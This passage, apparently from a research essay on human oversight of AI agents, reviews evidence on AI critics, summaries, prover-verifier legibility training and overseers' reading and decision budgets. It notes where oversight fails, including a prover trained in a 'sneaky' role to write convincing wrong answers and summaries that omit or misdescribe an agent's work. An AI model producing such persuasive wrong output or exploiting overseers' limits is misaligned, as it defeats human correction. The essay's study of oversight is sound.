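Studies of people who supervise automated vehicles are more encouraging. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had 30 people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a planning agent. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and recommended one, but the other plan was better in three missions out of eight. The operators saw basic information about the plans, that information plus the agent's reasoning, or both plus the agent's uncertainty about the plans' outcomes.

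With more information, operators were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They didn't take longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more. In the hiring experiment, greater trust came with people making worse use of what they knew, but here it came with a higher rate of catching bad recommendations.

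A review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues offers some support for this result. It covered 17 studies of transparency in automated systems, mostly for safety-critical work. Operators who could see more of what the automation was doing often understood the situation better and performed better, without a higher workload. The studies defined transparency in different ways, so the review can't establish how much information is best.

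Several things probably explain why these operators benefited when people reading AI reasoning often didn't. The displays were compact and helped with a choice the operators were already making. If one plan is faster and the other uses less fuel, a few figures make the comparison easier, much as the highlighted route did in the mazes. Bad recommendations were also common in Mercado's experiment, so operators had much more reason to look for them than an overseer whose agent is wrong once in a hundred outputs.

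The two studies also differ in the kind of information they added, not just in the amount. Each level of Mercado's display added something new, such as uncertainty, whereas the extensive reasoning in the hiring experiment mostly added two more arguments for the same conclusion. Unlike a third argument for a recommendation, information about uncertainty can help an operator judge when to doubt it.

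More information doesn't help every operator, even in this field. In the drone experiment described earlier, people with the most elaborate scheduling aid overlooked drones that needed attention. Mercado's operators, by contrast, could concentrate on one decision at a time, so reading more about it didn't distract them from anything else.

### Whether there is a peak

The best length must lie somewhere between no explanation and a log too long to read, but these experiments don't show where the catch rate is highest or whether it has one clear peak.

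Only Friedman and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall as explanations got longer, and their experiment was the smallest of those that varied length. In the LSAT experiment, scores were about the same with no explanation as with a summary, then fell with longer explanations. In the vehicle experiment, performance rose with every addition, but all the displays were fairly small. In the route and hiring experiments, agreement levelled off quickly. The best reading of these results is that a little relevant evidence helps, more text soon stops helping, and very long reasoning can make things worse. The short answers in these experiments concerned small, self-contained problems, so they don't show that 70 or 100 words is the ideal length for an agent's report.

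A better experiment would give every participant the same error and the same time limit, and randomly assign explanations of different lengths, such as 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 words. Every version would need to include the fact that exposes the error, because otherwise a longer explanation would help just by containing it. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 50% to 40% would take about 385 judgments of wrong outputs at each length by the usual statistical standards, while Friedman and colleagues had 168 across all three of their lengths.

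The length at which an explanation helps most probably depends on the task. If an engineer could redo a job in two minutes, she has no use for an explanation that takes five minutes to read, but the same explanation could be valuable for a job that would take her all day. The maze experiments partly support this, since explanations reduced overreliance only when the mazes were hard. But written directions didn't help even in the hard mazes, so difficulty alone doesn't justify a longer explanation.

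It's harder to say how expertise moves the peak. An expert can keep more details in mind and check a claim faster, so she may be able to use a longer explanation, but she also needs less of it. Education researchers have found that step-by-step guidance that helps beginners can hold back more advanced students, who have to reconcile it with what they already know. They call this the expertise reversal effect. Of the experiments described here, the screening study compared experts with others most clearly, and it found no difference in how the two groups responded to rationales. An expert's knowledge may therefore protect her less from a persuasive explanation than her employer expects.

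The inequality also implies that people will put up with less explanation as AI systems improve. In the earlier example, a check was worth six minutes when one answer in five was wrong. If only one in fifty is wrong, and a missed error still wastes 30 minutes, a check is worth 36 seconds, enough to read about 140 words. But at the same error rate, a mistake that would take a week of work (2,400 minutes) to repair justifies 48 minutes of checking. An agent about to delete the only copy of some records should therefore give its overseer more evidence than one about to rename a file, even if both are equally likely to be right.

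## Whether summaries and AI critics can carry more through the same limit

An overseer who can't read any faster could still learn more per minute if a model picked out what was worth her time. A model can summarise the record of an agent's work, or a second model can check the record for likely faults. Developers can also train the agent to write explanations that are quick for a person to check. Each approach can fit more useful information into the same few hundred words, but the overseer then depends on the model that chose those words.

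### Summaries and what they leave out

In the billing example, a 400-word summary leaves out over 99% of the 60,000-word log. If the log is too long for a model to handle at once, the model can summarise it in pieces and then summarise those summaries. Suppose each stage keeps any one important fact 90% of the time. The engineer needs to know both that the import skipped 212 records and that the backup is a copy of the new database. If omissions are independent, both facts survive both stages only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The chance may be lower if the model summarises the import and the backup separately, because each fact looks harmless on its own.

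People seem to miss many omissions even when they have the original text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people unlimited time to find every fault they could in short summaries of stories and articles roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. People working alone found a fault in 54% of the model-written summaries. When a model suggested faults, they found one in 78%. Most of the suggestions were about missing content. Many of these faults were minor and some of the suggestions were wrong, so the gap overstates how many serious omissions people missed. But an agent's log is far longer than a news article and harder to follow, which probably makes omissions from its summary harder to notice.

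A summary can cite a log line for each claim, so the engineer can check "backup complete" in seconds. That makes false claims easier to catch but doesn't help with omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no citation for her to follow.

### The first AI critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's work and lists what might be wrong with it. It usually attaches each comment to a quoted passage, so a person can check the comment against that passage. This should save time because checking a suspected fault is usually easier than searching for one. The automated command classifier described earlier does a similar job, except that it can block an action without human approval.

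Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a critic helps people find faults in misleading summaries, each written with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. People found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with up to eight suggestions from a critic, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. They took about the same time either way, or slightly longer with help because they had more faults to write down.

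The share of reported faults that were valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. But people reported more faults with help, so the number of invalid ones that someone has to deal with also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, but it also more often reported trivial problems and bugs that didn't exist.

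Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. The combined reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also included more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would help reviewers most.

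They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second reviewers without a critic. This suggests that critics can direct people to errors they would otherwise miss, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a mistaken critique. The code in these experiments was also short, and none of it was spread across several files as an agent's work usually is.

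### Newer tests with people

The most informative recent experiment suggests that an AI assistant helps more when it shows its evidence without giving its opinion. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, the model was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

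The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the model's output and compared their accuracy on those 280 sentences. Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

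People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided this harm but didn't help them.

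Jain and colleagues also tested a way to use less human attention. They used the model's judgment for sentences where its confidence was high, and people given quotations judged the other 280 (15% of the total). This combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. Each human judgment was a majority vote among several people, so a single overseer would probably do less well.

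These benefits didn't last. In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the full output, including the verdict and the model's confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than people with no help. So an organisation that tests a critic on new staff can't assume it will still help them a few months later. The experiment also doesn't show whether quotations save time, because the only speed reported is an average of about 14 ratings an hour across all ten groups.

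Two experiments also suggest that the form of help matters. In *ExCritique* (2026), people with limited time found more faulty AI-written explanations when they used a visual critique tool than when they used a simpler one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true when a program runs. Explanations in plain English gave the programmers no overall benefit.

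An overseer can also use a critic only to decide where to look. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a person checking a model's labels read the model's reasons to find the relevant passage, but judged the label from the passage alone. The researchers acknowledge that the model's framing could still have influenced the judgment.

### Training a model to write checkable explanations

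Critics and summaries work on text that an agent has already written. Training can make the agent's own text easier to read, and without such training it may become harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

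Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model in a game between a large "prover", which writes solutions, and a "verifier", which scores them. The verifier used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises a "helpful" role, with rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a "sneaky" role, with rewards for incorrect solutions that it finds convincing.
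3. The prover's new solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, so that the same tricks stop working.

A correct answer alone does not earn the prover a reward. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score loses 0.8. Any solution at or below the average loses 1, whether or not it is correct. In the sneaky role, the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions are swapped.

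The researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, again with a 45-second limit, to test whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the model's training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before this training, although the trained model solved many more problems.

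The prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correct answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover at about 60% of problems solved and the other model at about 80%.

The time limit makes it harder to say why people's judgments changed. An average reader gets through about 180 words in 45 seconds, so people may have judged the longer solutions badly partly because they couldn't finish them. Training a model to write less might bring some of the same benefit. The method also needs problems with known answers, which most agent work doesn't provide. The same training also produces a model skilled at writing convincing wrong answers. There is some evidence that these fool people more over time, but it comes from a small pilot study that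 Kirchner and colleagues think may be flawed.

The size of the verifier matters too. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and produced solutions that were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. If a small verifier stands in for a human reader, the instability suggests that this kind of training may stop working once models are far more capable than people. But Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

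Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get correct answers. The translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained in a version of the original game got 22.3% right, though Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap.

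A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. It could make an overseer's job harder if it explained these as clearly as the right ones. Kim and Lee didn't test this on people, but they noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured during training.

Other researchers have found the same basic problem using models as judges. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correct answers produced the least readable reasoning of the methods tested, 2.1 points below the original model. Because another model gave these scores, they may not match what people find easy to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that reasoning can make sense at each step while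 skipping something only a strong model could fill in. An overseer might find such an explanation clear but still be unable to check it.

### Errors that a model and its critic share

A critic won't catch an agent's error if it shares the wrong assumption behind it. Suppose the billing agent takes "backup complete" to mean that the old database is safe to delete. A critic based on the same model may make the same assumption and report no problem. The engineer then has two reassuring reports and is probably less likely to check than if she had no critic.

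Some evidence suggests that models judge work like their own more leniently. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. When they wrongly passed code, it was most often because they had missed incorrect behaviour.

Using a critic from a different company doesn't fully prevent shared errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025, mostly on multiple-choice tests. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so better critics may also be less independent.

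A shared critic can also make human reviewers' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper and the two groups were different people, so it can't show that the critique caused the closer agreement. But if the critique did, adding human reviewers who share it would provide less protection than adding independent ones.

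### Independent critics and spot checks

An organisation can reduce shared errors by choosing a critic that differs from the agent, and Song's experiment gives a rough idea of how much this helps. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each reviewed them in a new session, without the conversation that had produced them.

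| Reviews | Planted errors found (of 150) |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |
| One by each, if their misses were independent | 96 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. A second model found many errors that a second review by Claude didn't, but both models missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, about 11 more than expected if their misses were unrelated. Some of those errors may have been hard for any reviewer to find, including a person.

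It's not clear that the benefit came from using a different model. GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so it may just have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one review by each model, and the difference could be due to chance. A program decided which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords. Since 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

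Independent critics also give the overseer more to read. About 70% of the problems each model reported didn't match a planted error, though some may have been real faults. If the engineer needs five minutes to check each report, she can check six in half an hour and would expect to confirm about two. A critic with fewer false alarms could help her more even if it found fewer errors.

A critic's independence also depends on what it can see. The organisers of the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference used a second model to look for problems in AI-written reviews of submitted papers, and inspected every review it flagged. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that they didn't give this model the papers, so it could detect a badly written review but had no direct way to detect one that misdescribed its paper. Similarly, a critic that sees only an agent's summary has no direct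 way to detect whether the summary misdescribes the agent's work.

An overseer can avoid depending on any model's selection by reading parts of the original record herself, but random spot checks will probably miss the lines that matter to a particular decision. If the engineer reads 2,000 words from random places in the log, she has about a 3% chance of seeing any given line and about a 0.1% chance of seeing both lines she needs.

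Random checks are more useful for testing whether a summariser is reliable. If it leaves out something important from one log in ten, a person who compares 20 logs with their summaries has an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. Reading 20 logs as long as the billing log would take about 84 hours, so the task suits an auditor working over several months. A quicker test is to plant known faults in old logs and check whether they appear in the summaries.

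For everyday oversight, it makes more sense to check where the system is known to be weak. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as looking for the kinds of mistakes the system tended to make. Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the work, so their workshops don't show which approach caught the most errors.

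Targeted checks also have to change over time, since an overseer who looks only for familiar mistakes will miss new ones. For an irreversible step such as deleting a database, she can add a check that doesn't depend on a model, like a short, fixed program that compares the record counts.

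## An estimate of how much explanation an overseer can use

An organisation that wants its overseers to have time for such checks has to limit how much they read. None of the experiments described so far measured that limit for people who oversee AI agents. Other professions that monitor machines or inspect work have set limits, some with better evidence than others.

### Limits in other professions

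In a refinery or chemical plant, an alarm tells a control-room operator that something is wrong and needs a timely response. The best-known limits on alarms come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999 and last revised as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the association originally aimed for less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and considered two manageable and five probably too many. In the first ten minutes after something had gone wrong, it considered up to ten alarms manageable and more than 20 hard to cope with. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, uses similar numbers.

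These numbers come mostly from practice. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) explains that the guide grew out of a report for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes the research for the Executive as a survey of best practice. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (2016), VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets largely reflect the experience of the companies that took part and still need validating. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) bases the rate of one alarm every ten minutes on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to work out what has happened, act, and see the plant respond.

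Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. In Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), 39 volunteers handled between one and 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded about as quickly at ten alarms as at one, but did much worse at 20. A paper with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute. For *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp gave 25 professional operators 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour at a time. Chemical Processing reports that the operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue built up. At that speed, handling 30 alarms one by one would take about 13 minutes, longer than the ten minutes in which they arrived.

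Some experimental evidence supports the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes after an upset. The much lower limit for normal operation looks cautious by comparison, but operators in the simulator had nothing to do except answer alarms.

Limits on how fast people should inspect code come mostly from records of real reviews. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed 617 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects the developers removed, even after adjustment for their ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

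AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommends reviewing fewer than 300 to 500 lines of code an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The company that made the review software did the analysis. According to a passage Conley quotes, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But reviewers may go faster through simple code, which has fewer defects to find.

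A test at NASA gave mixed results. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages per hour with those that didn't. Up to 1994, inspections that kept to the rule found 15.6 defects on average, and the others found 7.4. From 1995, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although only 23 of the later inspections had kept to the rule. Over the whole period, inspections that kept to the rule found more defects in total but fewer per hour of effort. Shull and Seaman also looked for natural thresholds in their data but found no obvious ones.

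In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, developers had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers then found hardly any defects. Writing the notes may have led developers to fix their own mistakes, or reading them may have stopped reviewers from thinking. The company read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first possibility, because reviewers often argued with the notes. This shows that some reviewers were still thinking, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed.

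Data from clinics come closest to showing that extra messages do harm. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received over a million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

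A 30% drop for each additional reminder is steep enough that sending more could lead clinicians to accept fewer in total. If they accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit, they would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. The number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 to 0.49. By this calculation, the total peaks at about three reminders per visit, close to the 3.2 that the median clinician received, though the peak could be anywhere from two to five within the study's margin of error.

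The peak depends on reading a correlation as cause and effect. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other and didn't change how many reminders anyone received. A reminder that a clinician ignores may also come back at the next visit, so low acceptance could be causing the high numbers. The records also don't show which reminders clinicians were right to ignore. Acceptance didn't clearly vary with the number of patients or visits, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't generally decline over time. Those results count against the idea that these clinicians simply got used to reminders or had too much work.

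### A budget in words

For an overseer of AI agents, a first estimate needs only four numbers:

Usable words per hour = 60 minutes × share of time busy × share of busy time spent reading × words read per minute

If an overseer is busy for 70% of each hour, the ceiling described earlier, and spends half of that time reading at the average speed of 238 words a minute, she can read about 5,000 words an hour (60 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 238). With ten agents to oversee, she could read 500 words from each. She would have another 21 minutes for checking and deciding, or about two minutes per agent.

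This estimate is an illustrative upper bound, not a measured result. The reading speed is for ordinary prose, and the busy-time ceiling is only a rough guide. The choice of one half reserves as much time for checking as for reading, but no experiment supports it. The calculation also assumes that the overseer understands everything she reads, that all of it is relevant to her decisions, and that she loses no time switching between agents, so the amount she can use is probably lower.

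Even this generous figure is small compared with what agents write. The overseer could read a 400-word summary from each of ten agents in an hour, but the 60,000-word log from the billing example would take 12 hours of her working time.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% change in any of them changes the total by 10%. It also seems to imply that an overseer with twice as many agents can read half as much from each. But every agent needs checking as well, and the checks come out of the same 42 busy minutes. A better formula for one agent's share subtracts them first:

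Words per agent = words read per minute × (busy minutes per hour / number of agents − checking minutes per agent)

With ten agents and 2.1 minutes of checking for each, this gives the same 500 words. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Words per agent per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Reads 154 words a minute, as in one of the harder reading tests | 323 |
| Busy 60% of the time | 357 |
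| Busy 80% of the time | 643 |
| Each check takes 4 minutes | 48 |
| Each check takes half as long | 750 |
| Five agents | 1,500 |
| Twenty agents | 0 |

The estimate depends most on total checking time, which is the number of agents multiplied by the minutes each check takes. With 20 agents, checking fills all 42 minutes and the overseer can't read anything. If checks take four minutes each, she has time to read two or three sentences from each of her ten agents. A company that wants its overseers to use more explanation may therefore gain more from quicker checks, or from fewer agents per person, than from reports that are easier to read.

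The row with quicker checks represents an overseer who already knows the task. In the Louisiana experiments, professionals were no faster than students at 10 alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20. Halving the checking time is therefore a reasonable guess for busy periods.

Slow technical reading could cut the estimate much further than the table suggests. If a line of code contains ten words and symbols, 200 lines an hour is about 33 words a minute, a seventh of ordinary reading speed. That pace already includes the time reviewers spend looking for defects, so the overseer can spend all 42 minutes reading. She would get through about 1,400 words an hour, or 140 per agent.

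Time for checking helps only if people make the right checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. In the billing case, an engineer could spend her two minutes confirming that the new database opens and runs queries without discovering the skipped records.

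The overseer also shouldn't divide her reading evenly. If nine agents doing routine work send her 50 words each, she can still read about 4,500 words from a tenth whose next step would be to delete a database.

### A budget in decisions

The word budget says little about permission prompts. Suppose each prompt contains 20 words. Fifty of them add up to 1,000 words, about four minutes of reading and a fifth of the hourly budget. Yet the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after that many prompts. Too little time to read probably doesn't explain that fall, so an overseer needs a limit on decisions as well:

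Decisions per hour = busy minutes per hour / minutes per decision

If reading and checking take 4.2 minutes together, she can make ten decisions an hour; if they take ten minutes, she can make four. Ten is between the six and twelve alarms an hour that the alarm standards allow in normal running. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the ten agents and the even split between reading and checking were arbitrary choices.

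The number of decisions that reach her depends on the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. If each system produced 30 outputs an hour, she would review about 12 from the first or nine from the second, so only the second would stay within a limit of ten.

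An employer may not notice when overseers exceed the budget. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that organisations see the errors their reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, and that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time for each item. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, and an overseer who reviews ten an hour catches 60% of the errors. She catches 0.6 an hour and misses 0.4. If her employer doubles the number of outputs and her catch rate falls to 40%, she catches 0.8 an hour, which makes her record look better, but misses 1.2, three times as many as before.

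Hourly averages can hide overload too. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* describes a plant that averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, within the usual guideline, although 252 of that week's alarms arrived in two bursts lasting 70 minutes in total. Ten agents that all finish at noon would put their overseer in a similar position, even if she had nothing to do for the rest of the hour.

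Repetition may wear an overseer down, limiting her decisions further than time alone does. At ten decisions an hour, she reaches her fiftieth after five hours. Careful decisions may not tire her as quickly as permission prompts, but there is little evidence either way. In June 2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity* called for a study of how reviewers' reliability falls as requests accumulate. Its simulation had to assume a curve, and the safest share of actions to send for review rose from 64% to 72% when the assumed capacity rose from 25 requests to 50. The two catch rates Anthropic published that August roughly indicate the size of the decline, but not how it unfolds between the first prompt and the fiftieth or whether a break reverses it. A cautious organisation might keep each session well below 50 decisions, but the evidence doesn't support a particular number.

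Neither budget accounts for how rare faults are. At ten decisions an hour, an overseer sees a wrong output about once an hour if one in ten is wrong, but only once in 50 hours if one in 500 is. She will probably miss a larger share of faults when they are rare, even if she has plenty of time for each decision. At the lower rate, her employer would also have to wait about 1,000 hours for 20 real faults to estimate her catch rate. Planting one error in every 50 decisions would provide 20 in 100 hours, but would use up 2% of her decisions.

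### The case against a single limit

Many researchers would reject any general number. Cummings and colleagues argue that it is hard to predict when operators will become overloaded, because this depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of work, training, experience and other factors.

How many alarms an operator can handle depends on what each one requires her to do. Hollifield gives the example of a tank with three inlets and three outlets. If its level is too high, the operator has to work out which flow or combination of flows is responsible, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. If an alarm means that a pump has stopped, she restarts it or switches on the spare, and can handle several in ten minutes.

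People with the same training also disagree about which messages are useful. Atkinson had qualified operators from one plant respond to identical simulated alarms and rate each on a five-step scale from needing action to being a nuisance. Their agreement was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Even a correct, important and short alert might reach someone who can't use it at that moment.

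The objection is correct that no one limit suits every overseer, and a company can't use the estimate to choose between 400-word and 600-word reports. The estimate is much more useful for ruling out plans that far exceed anyone's capacity. If ten agents each produce a 60,000-word log every hour, an overseer would need 120 hours to read one hour's logs. Expertise or an easy task might double or triple what she can read, but neither could increase it 120-fold. The estimate also implies that if a company doubles the number of agents per overseer, she would have to halve both the checking time and the reading for each agent to stay within the same 42 minutes.

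A company could use the estimate to choose which lengths to test for a particular job, such as 250, 500 and 1,000 words per agent, in a test like the one proposed earlier. If overseers catch more errors with 1,000 words than with 500, without rejecting more good work, 500 was too low for that job. The company would need to repeat the test when the agents or tasks change, and as its overseers gain experience.

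## Whether a shared mental model can replace reports

An overseer who has worked with the same agent for months probably needs less explanation than a newcomer. If the engineer knows that her agent always counts the rows after a copy, she can skip the part of the report that describes the count. In 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas proposed that such knowledge explains how expert teams coordinate with so little talk. They called it a shared mental model, meaning that several team members have similar knowledge of the task and of what each member will do.

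A good enough mental model might let an overseer supervise more agents without reading any faster. But she can learn from it only what an agent usually does, and in the billing example she needed to know what had happened to 212 particular records.

### What the model contains and how researchers measure it

Researchers usually separate knowledge of the task (goals, procedures, equipment and likely problems) from knowledge of the team (each member's role and abilities, and how members depend on each other). The engineer's task knowledge might include roughly how many billing records exist. Her team knowledge might include the fact that the agent asks before deleting anything but not before changing the import program, and that it sometimes mishandles unusual dates.

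Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from people's answers. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes the main methods. Participants may rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, sort cards, place actions on a map or fill in a questionnaire. Ten concepts make 45 pairs to rate. A program called Pathfinder can turn the ratings into a network that keeps only the strongest links. If two engineers' networks have ten links each and share six of them, there are 14 different links in all, so a simple measure of similarity is 6/14, or 43%.

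Researchers measure accuracy by comparing each person's network with an expert's. People can have very similar models and all be wrong, just as an agent and its critic can share a wrong assumption.

The way researchers measure shared mental models can change the result. Across 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus examined how the similarity between team members' mental models related to teamwork processes such as planning and coordination. The correlation was 0.31 when researchers used Pathfinder networks and −0.05 when they used questionnaires. These figures rest on only three and five studies, respectively, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. They are still a reason not to assume that an overseer understands her agent just because she says so on a questionnaire.

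### How closely shared models go with performance

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies in a larger meta-analysis the same year, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues added newer studies, for a total of 128, and repeated the analysis under the same title. The table shows how strongly each kind of knowledge correlated with team performance, after adjustment for measurement error. Transactive memory means knowing which team member knows what.

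| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of team knowledge | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of models | 0.30 | not given |
| Accuracy of models | 0.34 | not given |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Shared mental models account for about 10% to 15% of the variation in performance between teams, which is useful but leaves most of the variation to other factors. In research from 2010, the correlation was weaker when researchers measured performance objectively (0.26) than when someone rated it (0.42), perhaps because raters give credit to teams that look well coordinated.

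These figures can't show whether accuracy matters more than similarity. The difference between 0.30 and 0.34 is well within the margin of error, and accuracy and similarity tend to go together, since people who all have the right answer also agree with each other.

The 2017 analysis is only a partial replication because it includes the original 65 studies. It also reports 4,943 teams in total but 7,775 for the correlation with performance, which suggests it counted some teams more than once. Shared mental models and transactive memory swapped places between the two analyses, so it would be unwise to rely on their order.

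Good performance could also produce shared models, because teams that work well together have more chance to learn how their colleagues think. Even if shared models improve performance, these correlations don't show that the models do so by making messages unnecessary.

### Believing, sharing and being right

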